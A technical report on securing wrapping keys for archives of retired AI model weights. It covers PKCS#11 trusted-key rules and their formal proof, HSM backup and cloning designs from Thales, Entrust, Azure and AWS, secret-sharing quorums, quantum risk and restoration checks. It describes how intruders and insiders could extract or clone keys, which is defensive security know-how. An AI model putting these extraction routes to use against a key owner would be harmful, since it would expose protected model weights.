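1. Every sensitive key in the module has wrap-with-trusted set from its creation, or is non-extractable from its creation.
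2. The security officer marks only candidate keys as trusted.
3. Candidate keys may wrap and unwrap other keys, and perform no other cryptographic operation at any time in their lives.
4. Key managers create candidate keys as non-extractable.
5. Key managers generate candidate keys afresh inside the module and never import them.

Rules 1 and 2 allow a sensitive key to be exported only if it is wrapped under a candidate key. Rule 3 blocks the wrap-then-decrypt attack because a candidate key cannot decrypt data. Rule 4 stops an attacker from exporting a trusted key and re-importing it with the decrypt attribute set. Rule 5 stops an attacker from importing a wrapping key whose value they know, and prevents anyone from importing the same wrapping key twice with different attributes.

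Focardi and Luccio define security relative to the accounts that an attacker controls. Let U be the set of all users and A the subset whose accounts the attacker can use. The module is "A-secure" if no sensitive key can leak even when the attacker sends any command available to the users in A. They claim that a module that follows all five rules is A-secure for every A that contains no key manager or security officer:

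A ∩ (U_KM ∪ U_SO) = ∅

"Sensitive" has a broader meaning here than the attribute of that name. It covers any key whose theft would let someone reproduce the module's functions elsewhere, including a wrapping key that opens an archive of model weights.

### What the proof established

Focardi and Luccio tested their claim with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The user writes formal rules describing what each participant can do, and states a property that should always hold. Tamarin then searches backwards for a sequence of steps that would violate the property. If the search finishes, Tamarin produces either such a sequence or a proof that none exists.

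The model covers symmetric keys, wrapping and unwrapping, the three roles, and the attributes that matter for export. To keep the search manageable, it gives the attacker unrestricted use of any key that can encrypt or decrypt data, and of any extractable key that lacks the wrap-with-trusted attribute. Focardi and Luccio argue that these simplifications only make the attacker stronger, so a proof in the model should also hold against a real intruder.

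The proof has to distinguish using a key from knowing its value, so the model uses a one-way function h, whose input nobody can work out from its output. An attacker who receives h(k) can perform any operation that k allows but does not learn k, and only learning k counts as a leak.

Tamarin proved that the attacker never learns the value of a trusted key, a key that was non-extractable from the start, or a key that had wrap-with-trusted set from the start. The result holds for any number of users, keys and sessions. Focardi and Luccio also used Tamarin to confirm that every action in the model is possible, since a model in which nobody could wrap anything would be trivially secure. The analysis takes about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop, and the model is public, so a developer could modify and rerun it.

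### One archived key, call by call

Let W be the wrapping key for an archive of retired models. W needs the PKCS#11 decrypt attribute because envelope encryption requires a model's plain data key outside the module, and an unwrap command would return only a handle to that key. The module therefore has to treat the wrapped data key as data and decrypt it. Because of Rule 3, W cannot be a trusted wrapping key.

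A custodian creates the key W as sensitive and extractable, with the wrap-with-trusted attribute set. A key manager generates a second key, T, which is non-extractable and can only wrap and unwrap, and the security officer marks it as trusted. The custodian wraps W under T and stores the result, E(T, W), outside the module as the archive copy.

Suppose an intruder has a normal user's password. They create a key X, with wrap and decrypt set, and try to extract W. In the table, h_W, h_T and h_X are the handles of W, T and X.

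| Intruder's call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value of h_W | Refused | W is sensitive |
| Wrap(h_W, h_X) | Refused | W accepts only a trusted wrapping key (Rule 1) |
| Unset wrap-with-trusted on h_W | Refused | Nobody can unset this attribute |
| Set trusted on h_X | Refused | Only the security officer can set it, and Rule 2 forbids it for X |
| Wrap(h_W, h_T) → E(T, W) | Accepted | T is trusted |
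| Decrypt(E(T, W), h_T) | Refused | T cannot decrypt data (Rule 3) |
| Set decrypt on h_T | Refused | Only T's owner, the key manager, can change its attributes |
| Wrap(h_T, h_X) | Refused | T is non-extractable (Rule 4) |
| Encrypt(k_A, h_T) | Refused | T cannot encrypt data (Rule 3) |

The intruder can obtain a wrapped copy of W but can't open it outside the module. Rule 5 doesn't appear in the table because people have to enforce it. If the intruder persuades a key manager to import a key whose value the intruder knows and present it as a candidate, the module may accept the import. The security officer then has to find out where the key came from and refuse to mark it as trusted.

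The custodian could have made W non-extractable instead, which Rule 1 also allows. The module would not wrap W, even under T, so the intruder would get nothing. But the developer would also have no wrapped copy of W to archive.

### A gap when keys return

Neither the table nor the five rules cover one call. The intruder can send E(T, W) back to the module, unwrap it under T, and ask for the new copy to be extractable with wrap-with-trusted unset. If the module allows this, the intruder gets a second, unprotected handle to W. They can then wrap W under X and decrypt the result, as in Clulow's original attack.

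In Focardi and Luccio's model this cannot happen, because the unwrap command automatically sets wrap-with-trusted on every key it imports. A real module may behave differently, because Focardi and Luccio note that a caller can specify attributes when unwrapping a key, and OASIS sets wrap-with-trusted to false by default. This gap is an inference from these documents, and nobody has reported exploiting it against this configuration, but a developer should close it before relying on the proof.

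PKCS#11 already lets the creator of a wrapping key give it an unwrap template, a list of attributes that the module applies to every key it unwraps with that key. The module then treats the caller's own choices as changes to an existing key, so if T's template sets wrap-with-trusted, the intruder's request to unset it fails. Focardi and Luccio dismiss unwrap templates as a false sense of security, because users can change a key's attributes after importing it. The objection is fair for decrypt, which a user can set later, but not for wrap-with-trusted, which nobody can unset.

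The key manager can also leave unwrap unset on T until the developer needs to restore W, which is practical for an archive because restorations are rare. An intruder who has E(T, W) then can't load it except during a restoration. A template is still advisable to cover that period.

### Wrapping that preserves attributes

A more thorough remedy is to include a key's attributes in the wrapped copy, in a form that nobody can alter. The module would then restore the attributes along with the key, whatever the caller requested. Focardi and Luccio call this a fundamental improvement and cite a 2019 analysis in which Dax and colleagues proved a version of it correct under certain assumptions. That version supports a hierarchy of wrapping keys, but relies on counters and authenticated handles that are not in the PKCS#11 standard.

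The idea of attaching attributes to wrapped keys in a cryptographically secure way has been before the standard's committee for more than a decade. After an unsuccessful proposal in 2014, *Secure Key Wrap* (Steel, 2015) proposed it again. A later draft, OASIS's *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2*, listed which attributes a module may wrap with a key. By July 2016, Steel had removed that list and left manufacturers to decide what to allow, but he was still asking the committee how a program should specify which attributes a module should include.

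Version 3.0 of the standard did not include the proposal, according to Focardi and Luccio. The current standard, OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023), probably does not include it either. The OASIS committee had stopped accepting new contributions to version 3.1 by February 2021, and in March 2023, four months before that version's publication date, a committee member was still suggesting names for new wrapping functions.

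Version 3.2 includes those functions as C_WrapKeyAuthenticated and C_UnwrapKeyAuthenticated. They use forms of AES that reveal whether anyone has altered the wrapped key, which helps against an attacker who tampers with an archive copy. They preserve the key's attributes only if the module also authenticates those attributes and enforces them on import. The 2023 proposal concerned a different safeguard, which lets the module choose the random starting value for each encryption, so it is unconfirmed that version 3.2 binds a key's attributes to the wrapped key.

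Version 3.2 may not be final yet. OASIS (2026) invited public comments until 17 May 2026 on a text its committee had approved in November 2025, and no further approval seems to have followed. Four organisations, including the module manufacturers Entrust and Utimaco, had by then submitted statements that they use the specification. A developer that wants attribute-preserving wrapping should ask its manufacturer what the wrapped copy contains, since a claim of support for version 3.2 would not show this.

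### Applying the rules to AWS CloudHSM

Focardi and Luccio found that AWS CloudHSM, a service that gives customers remote access to clusters of hardware modules, already had the access control they needed. Its users could share a key with others, who could then use the key but not change its attributes. AWS's crypto officer corresponds to the security officer, and its crypto user can serve as either a normal user or a key manager.

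To apply the rules to the archive, the developer would create a separate crypto user as key manager. This user would generate T with a recognisable label and share it with the custodian's account, and the crypto officer would mark T as trusted. The custodian would create W with wrap-with-trusted set, which Amazon's manual already recommended for sensitive keys. The manual also recommended trusted keys because they can carry an unwrap template, which is needed to close the re-import gap.

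The proof assumes the worst case, in which every user can use every key. On CloudHSM, the custodian could avoid sharing W with other accounts. An intruder with a production program's password would then have no access to W.

Focardi and Luccio based this on Amazon's documentation from 2021 and report no test on a live cluster, so a developer would have to check whether the current service behaves the same way. At the time, AWS was the only provider they knew of whose documentation suggested using wrap-with-trusted. They found no public technical documentation for the equivalent services from Microsoft and Utimaco, and could not tell whether IBM's service would support their scheme.

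### Limits of the proof for an archive

The proof assumes that key managers and security officers are honest and keep their credentials safe. Either role can defeat the scheme alone. The key manager owns T, so a dishonest one can set decrypt on it, wrap W under it and decrypt the result. A dishonest security officer can create a normal user, generate X under that account and mark X as trusted. Giving the two roles to different people therefore doesn't provide the protection of a two-person rule, and Focardi and Luccio allow one person to hold both. For a weight archive, each role's login should require two people, in line with the SL5 draft's rule on dual authorisation.

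An intruder can also use W without extracting it. Under PKCS#11, a logged-in user may perform any operation that the module supports, according to the OASIS usage guide. Focardi and Luccio accept this and promise only that the keys stay confidential. In their example, an intruder who briefly controls a certificate authority's module can issue false certificates, which the authority can revoke, but theft of the signing key would invalidate every certificate ever signed with it.

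The comparison is less reassuring for model weights, which nobody can revoke. If an archive holds 20 models with one data key each, an intruder who has the wrapped data keys and access to W needs only 20 decrypt commands to recover all the keys.

The analysis also treats encryption as unbreakable and covers only part of PKCS#11. It leaves out commands that derive one key from another, and other attacks Clulow found that exploit weak algorithms, such as wrapping a long key under a much shorter one that an attacker can guess. A proof about the interface also cannot show that a manufacturer has implemented it correctly, which is tested by attacking real devices.

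Rule 4 forbids T from ever leaving its module in wrapped form, which is the most awkward limit for a long-lived archive. A developer therefore can't protect T by wrapping it with another trusted key kept in a safer place. If the module that holds T fails, every archived copy of W, stored as E(T, W), becomes useless. The developer could generate a new T in a new module, but could wrap W again only if a working module still held W.

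T therefore needs copies in other modules, and PKCS#11 provides no safe way to make them under these rules. Focardi and Luccio suggest that the cloud provider's own mechanism for synchronising modules might be acceptable, but neither the standard nor their proof covers it. A developer could follow all five rules and still lose control of T if an engineer can add a spare module to the group that shares its keys.

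## Designs for backup, cloning and split custody

Whether that engineer succeeds depends on the module's manufacturer, because PKCS#11 lets each manufacturer decide how non-extractable keys are copied. An archive still needs copies, because no device is immune to equipment failure, physical damage or human error, as Thales warns in *Backup and Restore*.

Thales Luna and Entrust nShield are hardware security modules (HSMs) that customers run themselves, while Azure Managed HSM and AWS CloudHSM are cloud services. In all four designs, a group of modules shares a secret, and a module without that secret can't load copies of the group's keys. The evidence comes mostly from the companies' documentation, which describes how the designs should work but not how well they resist attack.

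### Thales Luna: cloning domains and backup modules

A Luna module contains one or more partitions, which are separate key stores with their own users. Cloning copies a key from one partition to another in encrypted form. According to Thales' *Domain Planning and Key Cloning*, both partitions must share a cloning domain, a secret that each partition normally receives when an administrator sets it up. Both partitions' settings must also allow cloning, and the Crypto Officer, the role that manages keys, needs credentials for both.

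Who holds the domain secret depends on how users log in. On modules with password login, an administrator types the secret as a line of text on a connected computer. Thales acknowledges that only procedure and trust stop staff from passing this text on. On modules with multifactor login, the module creates the secret and writes it in encrypted form to a red hardware token called an iKey. The owner can split the secret over several tokens so that no single person can supply it.

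Some Luna modules perform only backup functions. In Thales' *Backing Up k570 Root of Trust Keys*, the Crypto Officer runs a backup command that creates a new partition on such a module and sets the partition's password and cloning domain.

Suppose a former custodian has a backup module, its domain secret and the Crypto Officer's credential for the backup. They could set up their own Luna module with the same domain and clone the archive's wrapping key into it. The key would still be in Thales hardware, but they could use it to unwrap every data key they had collected. The backup and domain secret would not be enough without the credential.

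On the Luna USB model, a partition with firmware 7.7.3 or older has one cloning domain, which can't be changed without erasing the keys. From version 7.9.2, a partition can have up to three domains, and an administrator can add them later. A match on any one of them is enough for cloning, according to Thales' *Universal Cloning*. This helps an owner move old keys to new hardware, but an insider who can add a domain can also make it possible to clone keys to hardware outside the archive. A developer therefore needs to check all of a partition's current domains, not only the original one.

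Cloning is on by default. Thales' *HSM Capabilities and Policies* explains that an administrator can switch it off for a whole module, but the module then can't make backups. Before switching it off, a developer should find out whether switching it on again would erase the keys.

### Entrust nShield: encrypted files and administrator cards

An nShield module normally encrypts each key, together with the rules for its use, and an ordinary computer stores the result as a file. Modules that can load the same files form what Entrust calls a Security World. They all hold the same AES key, the module key, so an operator can back up the archive by copying its files.

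A new module needs the module key before it can join. According to Entrust's *Security World Keys* (2026), a file on the computer contains this key, encrypted under a secret that the owner has split across a set of administrator smart cards. When enough cardholders insert their cards, the module reassembles the secret and decrypts the key.

A new module has no secret of its own for reading the cards, so their contents are encrypted under a constant built into the firmware. Entrust says this encryption provides no confidentiality. Physical custody therefore protects a card's share, along with a passphrase if the owner has set one. Entrust's *Security Worlds* advises keeping the cards in a secure place away from the modules.

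Entrust warns that an attacker with enough administrator cards, any required passphrases and a copy of the files can recover the plain value of any key that only the module key protects. A stricter FIPS mode stops administrators from ordering a plain export of such a key, but Entrust's warning makes no exception for that mode.

The owner can also require a separate set of smart cards, called operator cards, to load a key. When creating such a key, the owner chooses whether administrators can recover it. If they can, the module makes an extra recovery copy, and either group of cardholders can release the key. If they can't, losing too many operator cards means losing the key. A developer that wants both recovery and tight control has to guard both sets of cards equally well.

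### Azure Managed HSM: the security domain

Microsoft's cloud service puts the shared secret in a file called the security domain, which contains the data encryption key unique to the customer's group of modules. According to Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs and sends Microsoft the public keys. Only the holder of an RSA private key can decrypt data encrypted with the matching public key. The service encrypts the security domain with the public keys so that opening it requires a chosen number of the private keys. The customer then downloads the file and distributes the private keys among its staff.

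Microsoft says it can't access a customer's keys without the security domain. The service generates the domain partly in hardware modules and partly in protected software environments, so this assurance depends on both.

A thief with the security domain, enough private keys and one backup could create their own Managed HSM and decrypt the customer's data. Microsoft treats a lost security domain as stolen. Its remedy is to decrypt everything with the current keys and move to a new instance with a new domain, though that doesn't protect copies the thief already has.

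A full restoration also brings back old permissions. Microsoft notes in its recovery instructions that the new module receives every key, attribute and role assignment from the time of the backup. Staff therefore need to review permissions before using the restored module.

### AWS CloudHSM: backups that stay with the provider

AWS gives customers no equivalent file to guard. It backs up each cluster of modules daily, and again whenever a customer adds or removes a module. The module encrypts the data before the data leaves it, and AWS says it doesn't have the key to decrypt the backups.

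Tutorials Dojo's *AWS CloudHSM Cheat Sheet*, a set of exam notes from 2023, gives the most specific description of that key, though it is a weaker source. According to the notes, the module encrypts each backup under a temporary key, then encrypts the temporary key under a persistent one derived from a manufacturer's key and an AWS key. If so, the customer holds neither the manufacturer's key nor the AWS key. Someone with both keys and a copy of the backup might be able to decrypt it without the customer's help, so AWS's assurance would depend on those two keys staying inside authentic modules.

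Customers can't download the backups and can restore them only to genuine modules in their own AWS account, according to an answer in AWS re:Post's *usage of private key after cluster initialization*. These limits stop a thief from loading a backup into a second-hand module, but they also mean that an archive that relies on the backups lasts only as long as the developer remains an AWS customer.

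An intruder who controls the developer's AWS account could create a second cluster from a backup. They would still need a module user's password, because account permissions don't give access to the module. But backups include both users and keys, so a password the developer has cancelled since the backup may work again in the new cluster. AWS advises customers who remove expired keys or inactive users to delete all existing backups. A developer with an archive would need to make a new backup before deleting the old ones.

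The two clusters can also go on sharing keys. Modules in a cluster copy keys to one another using a masking key, which AWS says nobody can export. Clusters made from the same backup have the same masking key, so someone with the right credentials could later copy new keys to the second cluster. An inventory that lists only the original cluster would miss these copies.

### Shamir's secret sharing

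Azure divides control of the security domain using Shamir's secret sharing, which lets any k of n people recover a secret while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The scheme hides the secret in a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1:

f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by the prime p. Custodian i receives the share f(i).

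Take a 2-of-3 scheme with p = 17, the secret 5 and the random coefficient 7, so that f(x) = 5 + 7x. The shares are:

- Custodian 1: 5 + 7 = 12
- Custodian 2: 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves 2
- Custodian 3: 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 9

Custodians 1 and 3 can recover the secret as follows:

1. They subtract their shares: 9 − 12 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17.
2. Their numbers differ by 2, so they divide 14 by 2 and get the slope, 7.
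3. They subtract the slope from the first share: 12 − 7 = 5.

On their own, Custodian 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope is 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes are equally likely, so the share doesn't narrow the choice. More computing power doesn't change this. For a 32-byte key, software can share each byte separately or use a prime larger than any possible key.

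The basic scheme doesn't detect mistakes. If custodian 3 misreads 9 as 10, the slope comes out as 16 and the secret as 13. The custodians need to test the recovered secret on encrypted data whose plaintext they know, one of the checks Barker and Barker recommend for stored keys.

To replace a custodian, the owner can choose a new random slope and issue new shares of the same secret, but the old shares can still be combined to recover it. In the 2-of-3 example, at least two of the old shares therefore have to be destroyed. A custodian who leaves with one old share can't use it to recover the secret unless someone else has kept another.

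### Reassembly and threshold decryption

When custodians combine their shares, the whole key exists in one place, if only for a few seconds, and whoever controls that place can copy the key. nShield modules limit this risk by reassembling the administrators' secret inside tamper-resistant hardware. If the custodians use a laptop instead, malware on it can copy the key, however large the quorum.

Threshold decryption avoids this by never assembling the key. Each custodian's device applies its share to the ciphertext and returns a partial result, and a coordinator combines them. This works well with some public-key methods. Suppose the private key is again 5, and unwrapping a data key requires 8⁵ modulo 103, where 8 is part of the ciphertext. The modulus 103 suits the example because the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, and the shares are calculated modulo 17.

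1. Custodian 1 uses the share 12 and returns 8¹² = 81.
2. Custodian 3 uses the share 9 and returns 8⁹ = 76.
3. The coordinator computes 81¹⁰ × 76⁸ = 14, which equals 8⁵.

The exponents 10 and 8 depend only on which custodians take part, so they needn't be secret. They work because 10 × 12 + 8 × 9 = 192, which is 5 modulo 17. The coordinator receives neither the private key nor any share. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

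Custodians of an archive therefore have to take part again for every data key. An intruder who corrupts the coordinator during one restoration gets that model's data key, but not the wrapping key that opens the rest. By contrast, the four products above use whole keys inside their modules. Threshold decryption is also possible with AES, but AES lacks the convenient arithmetic of the example, so the devices have to exchange many messages. The delay would probably be tolerable for a 32-byte data key, but the software is more complicated and therefore harder to check.

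### Choosing a quorum

A k-of-n quorum fails if more than n − k shares are lost, because too few remain, or if a thief obtains k shares. If each share is lost with probability p and stolen with probability q, independently of the others, the odds are:

P(key lost) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

P(key stolen) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares out of n. The table assumes that each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen over the same period. Both figures are illustrative, not measured.

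| Quorum | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy | 5% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.0008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.0005% |

Requiring every share protects very well against theft, but makes loss almost three times as likely as with a single copy. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to rerun an election in 2025 after one of three trustees lost a share, because all three were required. Moving from 3-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes theft about ten times as likely and loss about 120 times less likely, which is a good trade for a company that has promised to preserve its models.

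A 4-of-7 quorum does better than 3-of-5 on both counts, but the developer has to find seven reliable custodians and bring four together for each restoration. Microsoft warns that larger quorums mean more administration. It recommends requiring at least three people to open a security domain, although its example requires only two of four. On the table's assumptions, that example is about 30 times as exposed to theft as 3-of-5.

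The odds of losing the key also depend on how often someone checks the shares. Suppose the 5% chance of loss applies to each share each year. If custodians check every share annually and replace any that are missing, a 3-of-5 quorum has about a 1.2% chance of losing the key over ten years. If nobody checks for ten years, each share has a 40% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing the key rises to 32%. When a share is lost, custodians need to issue a complete new set, because someone else may have found the missing one.

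### When shares fail together

The calculation is badly wrong if one event can affect several shares. If a developer keeps three of five shares in the same office, a fire there destroys the key. A 1% chance of such a fire is about eight times the 0.12% in the table.

Shares kept in different buildings face a similar risk if their storage devices come from the same supplier. If all five custodians receive the same model of flash drive, one controller fault could make every share unreadable. Microsoft suggests encrypted USB drives for the private keys that open a security domain, but Barker and Barker advise using more reliable media for long-term keys. Using different types of media would reduce the risk, as would keeping paper copies in sealed envelopes, though paper is easier to photograph.

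Coercion affects people in the same way. Five employees may all obey the same executive, or live in a country whose government can compel them. A 0.1% chance that someone can pressure three of them at once would be about 13 times the 0.008% in the table. Microsoft advises customers to choose trusted employees with separate roles in different places. A custodian from another organisation, in another country, would be more independent, but would take longer to reach and might have interests of their own.

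A quorum also protects only the secret that the owner has split. Even if Azure's custodians keep all their private keys safe, they can lose the archive if nobody can find the security domain file. That file and the key backups need their own copies in separate places, because keeping them on the same disks as the weights recreates a single point of failure.

### Wrapped copies and quantum computers

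If someone steals a copy of a wrapped key, that copy keeps its original encryption even after the owner re-wraps the key. The choice of wrapping algorithm therefore matters more for an archived key than for one that protects a short conversation.

AES-256 should hold up well against quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack known, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, still far too many to be practical. RSA and elliptic-curve methods, two common forms of public-key encryption, are much more exposed because a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but an archive that must last for decades has to be designed for the possibility.

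nShield uses both kinds of encryption. For its current types of Security World, Entrust lists AES-256 for everyday copies of keys. Recovery copies use RSA or elliptic curves. The software stores both copies in the same record on the ordinary computer, and the public half of the recovery key is also on file there. A thief who takes these files could therefore wait for a quantum computer, work out the private recovery key and open the recovery copy without a single smart card. Entrust doesn't describe this attack, but it follows from the design. A developer can avoid it by making the key non-recoverable, at the cost of losing the key if too many operator cards are lost.

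Some older settings are a concern even without quantum computers. One type of Security World uses AES-256 for everyday copies but 1,024-bit RSA for recovery copies, a key length that NIST stopped accepting for new encryption after 2013. Entrust also says that nobody should still use Security Worlds based on triple-DES, an older cipher.

The same problem affects Azure's security domain. Shamir's scheme is safe from quantum computers, but the service encrypts the file under the custodians' RSA keys. If quantum computers broke RSA, a thief with the file and the public keys could calculate the private keys they needed, even if the custodians had kept their drives apart. The thief would then need only a key backup.

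Split custody doesn't have to depend on RSA. Thales' *Key backup feature tutorial* describes a backup method for its ProtectServer modules in which each custodian holds a random component. The module makes an AES key from these components, and AES also encrypts the backed-up keys. The software still offers triple-DES, so a developer has to confirm which cipher its staff used. Where public-key encryption is unavoidable, developers can ask manufacturers for ML-KEM, a replacement that NIST standardised in 2024 and that is designed to resist quantum computers.

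### Moving keys between manufacturers

When a module reaches the end of its life, a developer can usually replace it with a newer one of the same make. Thales supports cloning from Luna 6 to Luna 7 and to its cloud service, but newer firmware may restrict or reject old types of key, or reject keys that are too short. A developer that waits through several generations of hardware may no longer have a direct way to transfer its keys.

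Moving keys to another manufacturer's module is harder because the two makes share no cloning secret. AWS supports transfers of exportable keys to and from most commercial modules, using RSA to wrap the key. Anyone who records the transfer can keep the wrapped key and could later try to decrypt it with a quantum computer. Keys that the owner made non-exportable can't be transferred this way. Azure is stricter in one respect, since customers can't migrate keys even between two Managed HSM instances with different security domains.

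The usual solution, which AWS recommends for envelope encryption, is to leave the old wrapping key in place, create a new one in the new module and re-wrap the data keys under the new key. An archive of 20 models with one data key each needs only 20 re-wraps. The managers of the DNS root, the top level of the internet's naming system, also had to plan around a change of modules.

The developer has to do this while the old module, or a copy of it, still works. The data keys also pass through an ordinary computer unencrypted, and anyone who copies all 20 there no longer needs either module. Staff should use an isolated machine and test every newly wrapped key before they destroy the old wrapping key. If the developer believes that someone has copied the data keys, it also has to replace them and re-encrypt the weights, because a new wrapping key doesn't change the data keys.

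## Designs for checking a restoration before a key is released

Suppose a safety researcher wants to rerun a model her company retired three years ago, and its wrapping key exists only as a backup. Before anyone loads that backup, the company can check who is asking, where the key will go and whether it should still exist. The sequence below combines NIST's rules, product features and practices from other fields. No AI developer is known to have published a procedure like it.

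The checks can't stop a thief who is already able to load the backup into their own module, because they apply only to people who need the company's cooperation.

### The request and its approval

The researcher first writes a request that names the model, the key's identifier, the purpose, the module that will receive the key and the date staff will remove the key. Without these details, approvers can agree only to a restoration in general, and whoever carries it out can restore a different key from the one the approvers intended.

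Each approver should sign the whole restoration request. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signed claims about model files because a signature ties the author's identity to the contents. The same property prevents someone from using an approval for one model to restore another, or from changing the removal date after signing. The request also needs a number that staff accept only once, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.

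Approval by a quorum stops one insider from acting alone, but inserting a smart card proves only that a custodian took part. If the software doesn't show which key it is about to load, an operator can substitute another backup without the custodians noticing, even if they are watching. One custodian should compare the identifier on the package with the signed request before anyone uses a card.

### The receiving module and the package

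The custodians next need to know what device they are about to trust. Many devices offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity, its software or the keys it holds. The custodians send a random number, which the module includes in its statement, so that an impostor can't replay an old one. They then compare three details with their records:

- **Identity.** The module has to be on the developer's inventory, which excludes a second-hand device of the same make.
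- **Firmware.** An approved version excludes a genuine module with a known flaw.
- **Cloning domain.** The module must belong to the archive's domain and to no other, or the key could move on to hardware outside the archive.

A physical attack that extracts the device's signing key defeats all three comparisons.

The package also has to be authentic. Otherwise an insider could swap in another key, or edit the attribute record so that the module imports the right key with looser rules. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a signature format for models that would suit this purpose. According to the foundation, the format lists a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and covers the whole list with one signature. A developer could include the wrapped key, its attributes and the encrypted weights in that list.

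A valid signature shows who made the package and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the package is still current.

### How an old backup undoes later decisions

Restoring an old backup can undo security decisions the owner has made since, a problem known as rollback. In the following constructed example, each backup contains everything on the module.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The module makes a backup. It contains W, the wrapping key for one retired model, along with a custodian's account and a rule that one person may approve a restoration. |
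| 3 February | The developer dismisses the custodian and deletes her account. |
| 20 February | The developer starts requiring two approvers. |
| 10 March | A court orders the developer to delete the model. Staff destroy W in the module but leave the 2 TB of ciphertext in storage. |
| 15 June | The module fails, and an engineer restores the January backup to a replacement. |

On 15 June, W works again, the former custodian's password opens her account, and requests need only one approver. If she can reach the module and the wrapped data key, she can approve her own request and decrypt a model that the developer has told a court it deleted. The engineer may have done nothing dishonest. Two colleagues approved the restoration, the replacement was genuine, and the backup's signature was valid.

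Restoring an old CloudHSM backup can make cancelled passwords work again, and AWS (2020) introduced automatic deletion of old backups to help prevent this. A restored backup also brings back certificates, configuration and policies, according to Dendron's *Managing clusters*, an adapted copy of AWS's guide.

A destroyed key could return without anyone choosing an old backup. If a cluster has had active modules before, AWS automatically loads the latest backup onto a module that the customer adds. Scheduled backups are daily, so if a cluster's only module failed a few hours after staff destroyed a key, its replacement could restore the key.

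### Counters, lists and new wrapping keys

A monotonic counter is a number that can only go up. The module raises it after each deletion or change of rules and writes the current value into every backup. If the counter stood at 41 on 15 January and three later changes raised it to 44, the module would then reject a backup marked 41.

In June, though, the module that held the counter value of 44 has failed. Its replacement starts at zero and accepts the January copy. A counter inside the module therefore protects a working device but not its replacement, and people most often need a backup when a device has to be replaced. The developer can record the current value elsewhere, but then anyone who can lower that record can restore the old key. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model*, written for an open-source security chip, lists anti-rollback counters among the assets whose integrity needs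 protection.

A single counter is also too coarse for an archive, because it would reject the whole January backup even if the developer needed a different key in it that was still valid. Separate counters for each key would solve this, but this would create more records to protect.

A signed list of destroyed keys works even with a new module, because the list is kept outside the module. Custodians who checked the list in June would have found W on it. The list can also name deleted accounts and replaced rules. However, someone can replace the list with an older copy. A copy from 1 March, for example, doesn't record the destruction on 10 March. Each edition therefore needs a number and an expiry date.

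Software distributors face a similar problem when they withdraw a release. Mise's *packslip verification* explains that the installation tool mise stops if one of its lists has expired, has reverted to an earlier version or is unexpectedly missing. When the tool is offline, it looks up versions in a stored copy, which may be out of date. A module that the developer keeps off the network may also have an outdated list, because somebody has to carry the current one to it. Custodians who identify keys only by label may also miss a copy of W under another name.

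Another approach is to replace the wrapping key. Suppose the developer had retired W in March because of a suspected theft but wanted to keep the model. It could wrap the model's data key under a new key and delete the old wrapped copy. If someone then restored W in June, they could not use it to decrypt anything in current storage.

But the storage system's January backup may still hold the data key wrapped under W. If it does, restoring both January copies makes the data key available again. To protect the current ciphertext, the developer has to create a new data key and re-encrypt all 2 TB. The old data key will still decrypt any surviving copies of the old ciphertext. None of these steps changes the former custodian's account or the one-person approval rule.

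The developer can reduce these risks by loading an old backup onto a module with no network connection. Staff then delete every key and account that current records mark as removed, bring the rules up to date, and make a new backup before putting the module into service. This works only if current records survive outside the failed module. The old keys, accounts and rules remain on the module until the clean-up is finished, so the quorum should supervise the clean-up as well as the restoration.

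### Import, trial decryption and removal

Once the custodians know that the key is current, the module can import it. The imported copy needs at least the restrictions of the original, so a non-extractable key has to remain non-extractable. Otherwise, the restoration may make a later export possible.

A key must be extractable for the developer to archive it under a trusted wrapping key. Because the archive copy already exists, an unwrap template can make the key non-extractable when it is restored.

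The custodians should then check the result rather than rely on the command they typed. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* explains how Azure's service can provide signed proof that a key is inside a certified module. The custodians still need to check the key's attributes separately, because a key inside a module can be exportable.

Next, they decrypt a small test file whose contents they know. The developer prepares this file when it archives the model and gives the file its own data key, wrapped under the same wrapping key, so the test does not expose any key that decrypts the real weights. If the test fails, they learn that the copy is damaged or is the wrong one before anyone depends on it. The developer can also use the file in restoration drills.

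The record of restoration checks must be kept where the operators can't edit it. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, sets a relevant precedent for digital credentials. Its *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026) requires a pool of at least five witnesses, which are systems that confirm events affecting an organisation's keys. It recommends controlling access to the witnesses independently of the keys, so that a thief who takes the keys doesn't also gain control of the witnesses.

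A weight archive could send its log entries to an auditor's system and require a receipt before the module loads the key. If operators write the first entry after the key is loaded, the log depends on the honesty of people who already have access. AWS records calls to delete or restore backups in CloudTrail, its log of account activity (AWS, 2018). A developer would still have to send a copy of that log to an account that the archive's operators don't administer.

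Finally, staff remove the key on the date in the request, but automatic backups can leave copies behind. If staff load W on Monday morning and remove it on Thursday morning, a module that backs itself up every night will have made three copies. Staff have to delete those copies too, or use a module with automatic backups switched off.

### Erasing a model by destroying its key

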